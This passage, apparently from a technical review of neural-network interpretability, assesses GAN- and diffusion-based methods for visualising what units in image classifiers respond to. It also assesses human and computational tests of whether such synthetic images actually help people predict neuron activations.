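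The researchers calculated this for all 2,048 units, using the median change across 100 images of each breed. The calculation requires at least 204,800 altered images per breed, one for each combination of unit and starting image. StyleGAN-XL can generate them in about four hours, at 0.07 seconds each. ADM, a diffusion model that Sauer and colleagues used for comparison, took 40 seconds per image and would have needed over three months.

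A few units had very high scores and mainly changed leg length, eye size or ear length. Most were less specific, and units that changed the snout often also changed the ears and head. Across all the units, the changes in each measurement roughly followed a bell curve, with no separate group of strong specialists. Wehrheim and colleagues suggest in the supplement that several units usually represent a feature together. The tongue depended on relatively few units, while the head depended on many.

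### Returning the images to the classifier

The researchers also tested whether the altered images changed the classifier's decision. They counted a unit as relevant to a class if changing it shifted the probability of that class by more than 0.15 on average. Some units passed this threshold for one dog breed, and a few passed it for several. Changing one of these shared units altered visible features such as colour or snout length, and could make the classifier choose a different breed. No unit passed the threshold for the Border Collie. Among the fungi, only unit 1131 had such an effect. Changing it made the classifier label the bolete as a mushroom.

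They used the same connection to study changes in many units at once. To turn a pug into a Chihuahua, for instance, they searched for a change $\Delta r$ in the activations that minimises

$$L = -o_{\text{target}}(r+\Delta r) + 0.6\,o_{\text{orig}}(r+\Delta r) - 10\cos\big(f(r), f(r+\Delta r)\big).$$

Here $o$ is the classifier's raw score for a class and $f$ is the link. The first term raises the score for Chihuahua and the second lowers the score for pug. The third rewards a style code that points in nearly the same direction as the original, so the dog changes as little as possible. The search ends when the classifier labels the generated image as a Chihuahua, or after 2,000 steps.

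The ears grew steadily along the path from pug to Chihuahua. On the path from Border Collie to Chihuahua, the head, eyes and body became brighter around the point where the classifier's decision changed. The images just before and after that point looked the same to people, but the classifier's probabilities jumped. The visible changes may have brought the classifier close to switching, but the images can't show which small difference made it switch.

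### Familiar features from an unfamiliar change

If a unit responds to a certain curve and StyleGAN-XL can add that curve only by drawing a larger ear, the unit will look like an ear detector.

Returning the image to the classifier addresses part of this problem. It shows that the visible change affects the decision, and for the path from pug to Chihuahua, it confirms that the classifier labels the final image a Chihuahua. But this measures the effect of the whole new image. If the GAN adds other features typical of a pug along with the larger ear, the probability of "pug" may rise because of those features.

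A stricter check would rely on each class score in ResNet-50 being a weighted sum of the 2,048 activations plus a constant. If a unit has a weight of 0.5 for "pug" and we raise its activation by 2, the pug score should rise by 1. If the score for the generated image is instead 4 higher than for the image from the unaltered activations, the GAN has introduced changes beyond the one we made. It would also help to measure the unit's activation in the new image, since the published tests on single units measure class probabilities.

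The round-trip test doesn't settle this either, because it uses activations from real GAN outputs. Changing one unit without changing the other 2,047 can produce a combination of activations that no image causes. The link will still produce a style code for that combination, and the GAN will still generate an image from it, such as a dog.

The generated dog will probably be sharp even where the activations don't determine its appearance, because the mapping averages style codes instead of pixels. If the dog's ears could be up or down, the average code may produce a sharp picture of ears halfway between.

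The choice of training classes also limits what the link can show. ResNet-50 uses its 2,048 units to distinguish 1,000 classes, so some units may respond mainly to wheels or buildings. A link trained only on dogs learns only how each unit's activation varies among dogs, so it will show a wheel unit as some change to a dog. The program that names the parts is also limited, because it has no label for a wheel or for the grass behind the dog. The results describe what the units do in pictures of dogs, which may be a minor part of what they do.

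### Pure units that look mixed

The regression can mislead even with a perfect GAN. Suppose images differ only in ear length, $e$, and brightness, $b$, and the layer has two units:

$$r_1 = e + b, \qquad r_2 = b.$$

The link can recover both features exactly, because $b = r_2$ and $e = r_1 - r_2$. Raising $r_1$ by 1 while holding $r_2$ fixed lengthens the ears without changing the brightness, so the first unit gets a sparsity score of 1, although it responds equally to both features. Raising $r_2$ alone brightens the image and shortens the ears, so the second unit gets a score of 0, although it responds only to brightness.

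Running the image back through the classifier would not reveal this mistake, because in the brighter image with shorter ears, the second unit's activation really has risen by 1 and the first unit's hasn't changed. The image correctly shows how to change one unit without affecting the other, which is different from showing what the unit responds to. How much this mistake affects the results for ResNet-50 depends on how strongly its units' activations are correlated, but it is a reason to be careful with the sparsity scores and with any claim that a particular unit represents only the ears.

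A useful control would be to change random combinations of units by a comparable amount. If these combinations had sparsity scores as high as those of single units, the scores would not be evidence that single units are special. Another control would be to link StyleGAN-XL to networks trained on altered photographs, like those of Nguyen and colleagues.

Wehrheim and colleagues analysed only generated images and acknowledge that the method isn't yet ready for real ones. StyleGAN-XL reproduces photographs poorly even when it isn't linked to a classifier. Sauer and colleagues searched for the style codes that best matched 5,000 photographs, and the resulting images had an average structural similarity of 0.33 to the originals, on a scale where identical images score 1. Researchers can still test a finding without the GAN, for example by lengthening a dog's ears in a real photograph and measuring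 the unit's activation.

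## Diffusion models in place of GANs

StyleGAN-XL can generate only the kinds of images in its training set. Text-to-image diffusion models learn from much more varied collections of captioned images, and several recent methods use one in place of a GAN.

### Steering a diffusion model

A latent diffusion model such as Stable Diffusion works on a latent image, a small grid of numbers that a decoder can turn into a picture. During training, it learns to predict the noise added to latent images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes some of the predicted noise at each step until a clean latent image remains. PPGN's realism term relied on the same kind of correction. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the model uses at every step so that the picture comes to match the prompt.

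A search guided by a neuron's activation can adjust the prompt, the starting noise, or the latent image at each denoising step. BrainDiVE corrects the latent image in this way for brain responses. If the steps add no fresh noise, the prompt and the starting noise fully determine the picture, and the gradient can then pass from the neuron back through the picture and all the denoising steps.

*DiG-IN* adjusts the starting noise and the text vectors, using separate text vectors for each step. One test used four neurons in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier, all of which respond to some kind of water. The images made for one neuron did not strongly activate the other three, so the search had found differences between them that the word "water" doesn't capture. But the search began from a prompt naming an object in the training photographs that most activated the neuron, so the subject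 of the images came from those photographs.

The same method can alter a real photograph. Raising one neuron's activation in a picture of a fiddler crab added sand, and lowering it removed the sand. A penalty kept the crab almost unchanged, but the classifier's confidence in "fiddler crab" changed greatly, which shows that the background affects the classifier.

### Learning a prompt

Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, adjusted only the prompt. Their method, DiffExplainer, keeps some words fixed and treats one or more of the other word vectors as numbers to optimise. If $G(z,c)$ is the picture made from starting noise $z$ and prompt vectors $c$, the search for a hidden neuron looks for

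$$c^* = \arg\max_c \mathbb{E}_z\big[a(G(z,c))\big].$$

DiffExplainer averages over the noise $z$ because a prompt optimised for one noise pattern works only for that pattern. It draws fresh noise at every step of the search. It also uses a fast version of the diffusion model that needs fewer than ten denoising steps.

For CaffeNet's "bee" neuron, the search produced flowers without bees, whereas DGN-AM had produced bees. For "dog sled", it produced dogs, snow and trees without a sled. Pennisi and colleagues argue that DGN-AM's images don't reveal such biases because its generator can produce only what was in its training data. This overstates the limit, since that generator also produced cut-up objects and scenes it had never been trained on. A diffusion model is also limited by its training data. The flowers suggest that the "bee" neuron can be active without a bee, but the comparison was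 between pictures, not activations, so it doesn't show whether flowers or bees activate the neuron more.

Pennisi and colleagues also tried to automatically detect spurious features, which often accompany an object without being part of it, such as rocks behind a marmot. They compared their results with Salient ImageNet, in which people have labelled the five most important hidden neurons for each class as core or spurious. For each neuron, they generated ten images and used a segmentation program to find the class object. If the object filled too little of the images, they counted the neuron as spurious.

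Across 90 classes, the results agreed well with the human labels when a class's five neurons were all core or all spurious, with over 80% agreement for animals. When a class had both kinds, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. Pennisi and colleagues attribute this drop to the labels. Another possible cause is that the search raised the probability of the class as well as the neuron's activation, which may have made the images for a class's five neurons too similar to tell apart.

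One hundred computer science students rated how closely the images resembled the highlighted parts of real photographs. DiffExplainer averaged 3.08 out of 5, compared with 2.40 for a method that edits the pixels of a photograph. The researchers acknowledge that the search is unstable and that some starting points lead to unclear images.

### Prompts made of real words

DiffExplainer's optimised vectors usually don't correspond to any word, so nobody can read the prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, restricted the search to real words. The method has six steps:

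1. Put a learned vector of 768 numbers in front of an incomplete sentence, such as "a picture of a" followed by a blank.
2. Pass both to BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, which gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank.
3. Choose one word per blank and look up the same word in the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder.
4. Generate a picture from the completed sentence in four denoising steps.
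5. Run the picture through the target network and compute the loss from the neuron's activation.
6. Use the gradient to adjust the learned vector, and repeat.

BERT, Stable Diffusion and the target network keep their weights. If $n$ is the neuron's output, the loss is

$$\ell(n) = \begin{cases} -n & \text{for a hidden neuron,}\\ -\log n & \text{for a class neuron.}\end{cases}$$

For a class, $n$ is the softmax probability, so the search raises its logarithm, as in PPGN.

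Choosing a word is hard to optimise with gradients, because a small change in BERT's scores usually leaves the chosen word and the picture the same, so the gradient is zero. DEXTER uses Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest-scoring word, but computes the gradient as if the choice were a smooth mixture of words. Suppose "fence" scores 2 and "bird" scores 1 after the noise, and no other word comes close. The prompt contains only "fence", but DEXTER computes the gradient as if the word were 73% "fence" and 27% "bird", to estimate whether moving towards "bird" would raise the activation. This estimate is approximate because the diffusion model never draws the mixture.

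In early trials, the gradient that reached the learned vector was too weak for the search to work reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues added a second loss that trains BERT to predict the most successful word so far for each blank. A word's success is its average result over all the times BERT has chosen it, so a single lucky picture can't determine which word ranks highest.

To test the prompts, the researchers generated 100 pictures for each of 30 ImageNet classes and counted how many of them a robust ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class. According to Salient ImageNet, the five most important hidden neurons were all spurious for half the classes and all core for the other half.

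| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER, one word, no memory | 11.1% | 36.3% |
| DEXTER, one word, with memory | 34.0% | 53.9% |
| DEXTER, several words, no memory | 15.5% | 8.1% |
| DEXTER, several words, with memory | 63.0% | 87.9% |

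For core classes, the full DEXTER method did barely better than using the class name as the prompt. Its advantage was in the spurious classes, where adding the right surroundings helps, though results varied widely between classes. Without the memory of successful words, the search did far worse than the class name. DEXTER therefore seems to depend heavily on trying words and keeping the good ones, and less on the gradient through the diffusion model. DiffExplainer's low score is not a fair measure of that method, because turning its prompts into captions discards whatever its vectors encoded beyond words.

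The researchers also started some searches from a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger". The final scores were about the same, which they take as evidence that biases in BERT or Stable Diffusion don't carry over into the results. But the test shows only that the starting word matters little, and Stable Diffusion could still add the same typical background to every picture.

### Finding and describing biases

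The clearest evidence for DEXTER comes from classifiers with a known bias. In the Waterbirds dataset, most land birds appear on land and most water birds near water. For a classifier trained on this dataset, DEXTER found "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for land birds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for water birds. None of these words names a bird, so the classifier had apparently learned the backgrounds. CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs in which few of the blond people are men. For a blond-hair classifier trained on it, the words DEXTER found included "woman" and "girl".

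Carnemolla and colleagues then used the words to sort the training photographs into groups and trained new classifiers to do well on every group. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 62.6% with ordinary training to 90.5% on Waterbirds, and from 47.7% to 91.3% on CelebA. The best competing methods reached 92.4% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA, but they needed the training photographs to find the biases, while DEXTER needed them only for the retraining. Because accuracy was measured on real photographs, these results support the words with evidence that doesn't depend on the synthesised pictures.

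DEXTER can also produce a written explanation. It collects 50 pictures that the classifier assigns to the chosen class, and a version of ChatGPT describes each in one sentence. A second instance reads only the descriptions, lists the features the classifier seems to use and concludes whether the class is biased.

The researchers tested this on two classifiers that distinguished faces of people aged 20 to 29 from those aged 50 to 59. One was trained on balanced data, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. All four reports, one per class and classifier, gave the correct overall verdict. But the report on the biased younger class discussed skin tone and facial features before mentioning a "slight focus" on men, and the one on the biased older class also listed youthful features and light skin as problems. The researchers had introduced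 only the gender bias, but a reader could not have known which of the reported problems to act on.

In a study with 100 online participants, people gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5. They learned from the question whether the classifier was biased and then rated whether the report identified this, so the rating doesn't show that they could have discovered the bias from the report. The reports also had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.92 to ones written from descriptions of the training photographs. This is hard to interpret without knowing how similar reports on different classifiers are, because all the reports describe faces in the same format.

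To check for invented features, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most important visual cue from each report on the 30 ImageNet classes and added it to a prompt with the class name. The share of pictures assigned to the intended class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It increased for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three, most clearly for "rifle", where the cue was people in dark clothing. This is reasonable evidence that most cues are useful, but the classifier may respond to the cue itself, or the cue may help Stable Diffusion draw a better example of the object. Adding the cue to a picture without the object would distinguish these explanations.

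### Searching for words without gradients

The gradient may be unnecessary if remembering good words matters more. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) works without it, using a language model to suggest words and a diffusion model to generate images from them. *LINE* aims mainly to describe a neuron in words, but it chooses the description by measuring the neuron's response to the generated images, which also serve as a visual explanation.

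The search starts with a list of ten ImageNet classes, five whose photographs most activate the neuron and five chosen at random. In each round, the language model receives the list with its scores and suggests a new concept. Stable Diffusion XL, a newer version of Stable Diffusion, generates five images of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model suggests a broader concept that summarises the top three, and the concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's description. For one neuron, the search moved from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, about a quarter of the final descriptions were not in the initial vocabulary.

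LINE needs only activations, so it can use any image generator. DiffExplainer and DEXTER need gradients through the whole pipeline, which takes much more memory. In a comparison on the robust ResNet-50, LINE's images activated the neurons more than DEXTER's on average, but often less than DiffExplainer's.

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested the descriptions on a benchmark that also uses generated images. It measures how often an image generated from a description activates the neuron more than a random photograph does. LINE scored 0.95, and the best of three other methods scored 0.84. The benchmark used the same image generator as LINE, which could have given LINE an advantage. With a different generator, FLUX, LINE's score fell but remained above the others.

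A second test, which used no generated images, measured how well the similarity between photographs and a description predicted the neuron's activation. LINE again had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, against 0.041 for the next best method. A description can name something that strongly excites a neuron and still predict very little about the neuron's response to most photographs.

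### A diffusion model as the target network

In all these methods, the diffusion model only supplies the pictures. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) instead studied what the parts of a diffusion model respond to. Their method, latent visualisation by optimisation, applies activation maximisation to a layer of a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model fine-tuned on pictures in 50 artistic styles.

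They compared two kinds of target. The first was a single channel of the layer, a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions. The second was a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Such a feature has an activation, as a neuron does, but should respond to only one concept, whereas a neuron may respond to several.

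The diffusion model runs the same network at up to 1,000 noise levels, or time steps, and a feature may respond to different things at each. Making an image for every step would be impractical, so the researchers ran the model on its training set and counted how often each feature was among the 20 most active at each step. For each feature, they then chose up to three peaks in this count, at least 100 steps apart, and ran a separate search for each peak.

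**Matched noise.** At a given step, the network expects a latent image with a certain amount of noise. The search therefore adds noise to its latent image $z$ before each pass:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is fresh random noise, and the diffusion model's schedule sets $\bar\alpha_t$. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.36$, the network receives 0.6 times the latent image plus 0.8 times the noise. The reasoning is sound, but the results were inconclusive. Matched noise made hills and trees clearer for one channel but made the fur look worse for another, so the researchers ran both versions for each feature and kept the better image.

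The researchers first generated a picture while artificially amplifying the chosen feature, then started the search from that picture. Without this step, the search ended in high-frequency noise for every channel and feature in the test. But because the starting picture reflects the feature's effect on the output, the final image may retain content unrelated to what activates the feature. During tuning, a house-like shape appeared for one channel and turned out to come from the random seed, because unrelated channels gave the same shape with that seed. The researchers therefore compared five seeds for each feature.

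**Regularisers.** The search changes the latent image directly, with no trained generator to restrict it, so it needs hand-made penalties like those of the early pixel searches. It applies small random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and weakens high frequencies in the gradient. Two new penalties keep the latent image within the range the decoder can handle. One penalises values above 3 or below −3. Before averaging, a value of 4 gets a penalty of 1 and a value of 2.5 gets none. The other keeps the mean near 0 and the standard deviation near 1. The channels also needed smoothing and a total variation penalty, but the sparse autoencoder's features did better without them.

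The images for single channels were mostly hard to interpret. One channel's images mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers, and the training pictures that activated it most showed dogs, cats and bears. Many of the sparse autoencoder's features gave clearer images, including human figures, roses and cables. The most interesting was feature 9984, whose images showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The training pictures that activated it most shared this diagonal layout but no object or texture. Pictures made by amplifying the feature did not show the diagonal, so the search probably didn't inherit it from the starting image. The feature's strongest image gave an activation of 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal use.

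Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged all of this by eye, on one layer of one model, and don't say what proportion of features gave clear images. They also chose the settings by looking at the results. For feature 14, stronger random shifts and rotations turned a muddy texture into cables, which matched its training pictures. The stronger settings may have revealed what the feature responds to, but choosing settings by eye makes the images weaker evidence, as with DGN-AM. Mirroring the training pictures would be an easy way to test whether feature 9984 responds to the direction of the diagonal. If it does, its activation should fall.

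### What words leave out

A search limited to words finds the best picture that words can describe. For hidden neurons, DEXTER fills in one blank in the prompt "a picture of a ___", so every result is a picture of one thing. Suppose a neuron responds to closely spaced parallel curves. The search might choose "shell", because pictures of shells contain many such curves, and Stable Diffusion would add sand and sunlight. The picture would look better than a pattern of bare curves, but we would learn less about the neuron from it.

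The studies show some signs of this problem. Online participants compared images with the highlighted regions of photographs. They more often matched DEXTER's images by meaning or context, and DiffExplainer's by shape, texture or colour. DiffExplainer also often reached higher activations than LINE. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to meaningless artefacts, which gradient methods can exploit, but a nameless texture that activates the neuron would produce the same result.

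LINE also failed to find "graduation attire" for one neuron, partly because none of the ImageNet classes it started from was related. It failed on abstract concepts such as "weighted axis" when the image generator could not draw them. Words can describe some patterns, such as "polka dots", which LINE's instructions to the language model include as an example. But its prompts always specify a realistic photo and a random camera angle, which would make a fixed diagonal layout like that of feature 9984 hard to find.

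Measures of image quality don't reveal the loss. On a scale that compares pictures with the phrases "good photo" and "bad photo", DEXTER scored 0.94, DiffExplainer 0.89 and DGN-AM 0.74. A second version measures whether the picture is a good photo of the class, so an accurate picture of a spurious feature scores lower because the object is missing.

A better check is to compare the generated images with the photographs that most activate the neuron. If the photographs activate it clearly more strongly, the words have probably missed something it responds to. If the generated images activate it just as strongly, some of their details may still be irrelevant. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the named object from real photographs, much as Nguyen and colleagues had removed the bird from its branch. Removing a volcano and a steam train reduced two neurons' activations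 to almost zero, but for other neurons the editing sometimes left the object in place or added artefacts.

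## Whether the images help people predict what a neuron does

To evaluate DEXTER, Carnemolla and colleagues asked people to rate its explanations, and Schneider and Vlachos asked people to describe ClaDec's reconstructions. People can do either without knowing how a neuron would respond to a new photograph. A more demanding test is to have them predict the response. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

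$$U = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{with explanation}) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{without explanation}).$$

If people are right 80% of the time with the synthesised images and 60% without them, the images raise accuracy by 20 percentage points. Measuring accuracy without the images is necessary because people can often guess well from the photograph alone.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) developed a test of this kind in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. They treated whole channels of GoogLeNet as units, averaging each channel's activation over all positions in the image. In the standard version, a participant sees nine reference images that strongly activate the unit and nine that activate it very weakly. The participant also sees two new photographs, one from each extreme,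 and chooses the one that activates the unit more.

The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made with the method in *Feature Visualization*, which uses hand-made priors and no trained generator. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 10 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 82% | 92% |
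| Second, 23 participants | Nine strong, nine weak | 72% | 91% |
| Second, 23 participants | One strong | 64% | 73% |

Participants who saw no reference images scored close to 50%, so the synthetic images did help. But photographs helped more. With photographs, participants also answered about 3.7 seconds faster and felt more confident. The result surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline.

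Experts on this kind of network did no better than other participants. Participants did only slightly better on units that *Feature Visualization* had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't significant. The study had so few participants that it could have missed small differences, but hand-picked examples probably don't explain much of the method's appeal.

The test may favour photographs, because the images people choose between are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues justify this by saying that the explanations are meant to help people understand how networks respond to natural inputs. This is reasonable for most uses, but it means the test can't detect anything synthetic images reveal about unnatural inputs.

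*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) discusses a trial in which a participant can pick the right answer without being able to say what the unit detects. The weakly activating photographs make it obvious that the unit doesn't detect corn, and that is enough to choose correctly. The paper's control experiment replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit, so anyone who still scores above 50% must be relying on the weakly activating images.

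An answer like this is probably easier to rule out with photographs, because their subjects are easy to name. That may explain some of the photographs' advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because they were also nine points ahead when participants saw one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones.

### Covering part of a photograph

The main argument for synthesis was that it can separate what a unit responds to from what usually appears beside it, such as a lawn mower from the grass. Asking people to choose between two photographs hardly tests this, because someone who wrongly believes the unit responds to grass will usually still pick the photograph with the mower, since it usually shows grass too.

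Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether people understand what causes a unit to activate in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They started with a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide covering part of it. They put one square where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. For example, someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' heads should choose the copy in which the head is visible.

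The study had 323 online participants, and two of the researchers also took the test as experts. The online participants scored as follows:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic, again without a generator | 67% |
| Photographs, alone or in two modified sets | 66–67% |

One of the modified sets combined five photographs with four synthetic images. The other contained photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch.

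By the formula above, the synthetic images added only seven points. Two simple rules that don't use the reference images were each right about 63% of the time: choosing the copy that left the main object visible, and choosing the copy whose square covered the plainer area. The experts did only one to six points better than the online participants, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the low scores.

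The result does not support the claim that synthetic images are especially good at showing causes. Photographs had helped more than synthetic images when people chose between two whole photographs, but they did not here. Perhaps they mainly help people recognise similar photographs, which does little to help them find the important part of one. But all the scores were so close to the 60% baseline that a modest difference between the kinds of image would have been hard to detect.

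The squares also limit what the test can measure. A square this large can cover both a dog's eye and much of its face, so participants rarely had to decide whether the unit responds to the eye or the face. Scores tended to be higher when the two squares had very different effects on the activation, which suggests that some questions were hard whatever the reference images showed.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

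GoogLeNet dates from 2014, and newer networks might be easier to understand. Larger networks have more units, so each unit could respond to a single feature. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* by asking people to choose between two photographs. They compared nine networks with 6.8 million to 89 million weights, trained on one million to 400 million images. They tested about 84 random units per network and had 30 people judge each unit. Of more than 130,000 responses, 76,000 passed their quality checks.

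With photographs as reference images, people scored about 80% for every network. They scored no higher for any other network than for GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest, and slightly lower for the most recent designs. Photographs helped more than synthetic images for every network tested with both. The researchers left out synthetic images for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because there was no generally accepted way to make them.

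Synthetic images tended to be less helpful for networks that classified more accurately. The synthesis method may explain this, because researchers had developed it mostly on GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network, but couldn't revisit every choice in the method. The scores with photographs don't depend on these choices, so they are better evidence that scale doesn't make units easier to interpret. Larger networks could still be understandable in other ways, for example if they represent features with groups of units.

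In the earlier tests, the two photographs came from the extremes of each unit's activations. For two of the networks, the researchers repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile. A photograph at that percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does, but scores dropped sharply when the reference images were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic.

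The 82% in the original experiment therefore comes from the easiest possible questions. On slightly harder ones, synthetic images of a unit's strongest activations barely helped people.

### Images made with a generator

All three studies used synthetic images optimised without a trained generator. No one seems to have run a similar prediction test on images from GANs, decoders or diffusion models yet. This may be partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to measure interpretability, which is why Szokalski and Modrzejewski judged their diffusion model's features by eye.

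Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) came closest to testing whether the images help people predict what a neuron does, in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used PPGN to make 100 images for each of 3,299 AlexNet neurons. Five or six people looked at each set and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common, and if so, what it was.

| Layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" answers |
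|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% |
| fc6 | 21.0% | 3.1% |
| Output | 71.2% | 59.3% |

When people agreed about an output neuron, the object they named matched its class 95.4% of the time. For hidden neurons, it matched the subject of the most activating photograph 34.1% of the time in the fifth convolutional layer and 23.3% in fc6.

These figures suggest that a generator's images make it easy to recognise what output neurons respond to, but not what most hidden neurons respond to. However, participants had to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a neuron with an obvious preference for stripes would have counted as a failure. Recognising an object is also different from predicting an activation. Gale and colleagues did not test the same neurons with other kinds of synthetic images.

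*VITAL* tested newer images on 58 people, but its method also works without a generator. It adjusts an image until the activations it produces in several layers are distributed like those of real photographs. Participants rated these images higher than those from earlier synthesis methods, and their own descriptions of them came closer to the class name. They also compared the images for hidden neurons with the parts of photographs that most activated those neurons. *VITAL* had an advantage in this comparison because it uses such photographs to make its images. In a choice test like the earlier ones, *VITAL* did best among the methods compared.

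Some of the earlier findings probably apply to generators too. People struggled with less extreme photographs even when the reference images were real, so more realistic synthetic images are unlikely to solve this problem. But they might narrow the gap between how much synthetic images and photographs help people. A few of Borowski and colleagues' participants found the synthetic images exhausting to interpret, and a GAN's images look more like the photographs people have to choose between.

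A higher score wouldn't necessarily mean that the generated images were more accurate. Suppose a neuron responds only to lawn mowers, but the generator adds grass to every image. Someone who concludes that the neuron detects grass will correctly choose a photograph of a mower on a lawn over one of a kitchen. The generator's mistake doesn't lower the score because mowers and grass usually appear together in the test photographs too. If we cover the mower in one copy of the photograph and the grass in another, the same person will probably choose the wrong copy. Covering parts of photographs is therefore a better test for generated images.

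Diffusion models guided by prompts have a further weakness. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that turning an image into a prompt inevitably loses information, and that the loss is worse for units inside the network. The paper proposes an alternative to these prompts, so it isn't a neutral source, but DEXTER and LINE showed signs of the same problem.

Decoded images would need a different test, because they show what a layer keeps from one photograph, not what excites a neuron. People could look at a photograph and its reconstruction, then predict which of two edits to the photograph would change the layer's activations more.

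### How the network processes the images

Researchers can also test synthetic images without participants. If an image made for the "cat" neuron shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) applied this test to the output neurons of GoogLeNet, whose classes are known.

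For each layer, they measured how similar the activations were for three kinds of pairs:

- two photographs of the same class, such as two cats ($s_{\text{same}}$)
- two photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane ($s_{\text{diff}}$)
- a photograph and a synthetic image for the same class ($s_{\text{syn}}$)

The measure was a rank correlation, which is high when the same units are among the most active for both images. They then put the synthetic images on a scale where different classes score 0 and the same class scores 1:

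$$\text{score} = \frac{s_{\text{syn}} - s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}} - s_{\text{diff}}}.$$

If the three similarities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.26, in the order listed, the synthetic images score $0.06/0.3 = 0.2$.

The score was around zero through the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat resembled a photograph of a cat no more than a photograph of a pizza did. Geirhos and colleagues accept that synthetic images may differ from photographs in simple features such as edges, but the low scores extended to layers thought to detect parts of objects. They conclude that the synthetic images do not explain how the network processes natural images.

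This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Photographs of the same class often share a background as well as an object, so an image that accurately showed only the object might still score below 1. But shared backgrounds can't easily explain a score near zero in the layers that detect object parts.

This check again used synthetic images made with the method from *Feature Visualization*. Images from a GAN or diffusion model would probably score higher, but a high score would be hard to interpret. A diffusion model given only the word "cat" would produce images of cats that activate many of the same units as photographs of cats, without using any information from the neuron. Geirhos and colleagues themselves say that passing the check doesn't guarantee that a method is trustworthy.

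Realistic images may also differ from photographs in ways people don't notice. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) found that hidden neurons in two classifiers responded differently to photographs than to images from Stable Diffusion. It also found such differences with a second generator, FLUX. The study didn't compare the size of these differences with the size of those between classes, so it doesn't show how diffusion images would score on the check.

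### What the strongest activation says about other inputs

Even a perfect preferred input gives limited information. Geirhos and colleagues studied what someone could predict from knowing exactly which inputs give a neuron's highest and lowest activations, and the values of those activations. For any new input, that person could guess the midpoint of the two values, which is never wrong by more than half the range but ignores what the images show.

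Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no rule for predicting activations from the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, there is a network with the same two extremes on which the rule does at least this badly for some input. No such rule can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest.

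The neuron with two pixels shows why. Let each pixel range from 0 to 1, as in the proof, and compare two neurons:

$$a = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad b = x_1 - 3x_2 + 2.$$

Suppose two neurons both have their highest activation, 3, at $(1, 0)$ and their lowest, −1, at $(0, 1)$. For the image $(1, 1)$, the first neuron's activation is 2, which is closer to the maximum, and the second's is 0, which is closer to the minimum. The two extreme images are the same for both neurons, so we can't tell from them which neuron we have.

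Extra knowledge about the neuron can help. If its activation changes slowly enough between similar images, the images that activate it most and least show which of those extremes a new input is closer to. If the neuron computes a weighted sum of a single number, those two images determine its response to every input. Researchers rarely know anything this useful about a hidden neuron.

Using a generator $G$ doesn't avoid the problem. The activation $a(G(h))$ is a function of the code $h$, and knowing its highest and lowest values isn't necessarily enough to predict the values between them. Samples with a range of activations would provide information that the proof leaves out.

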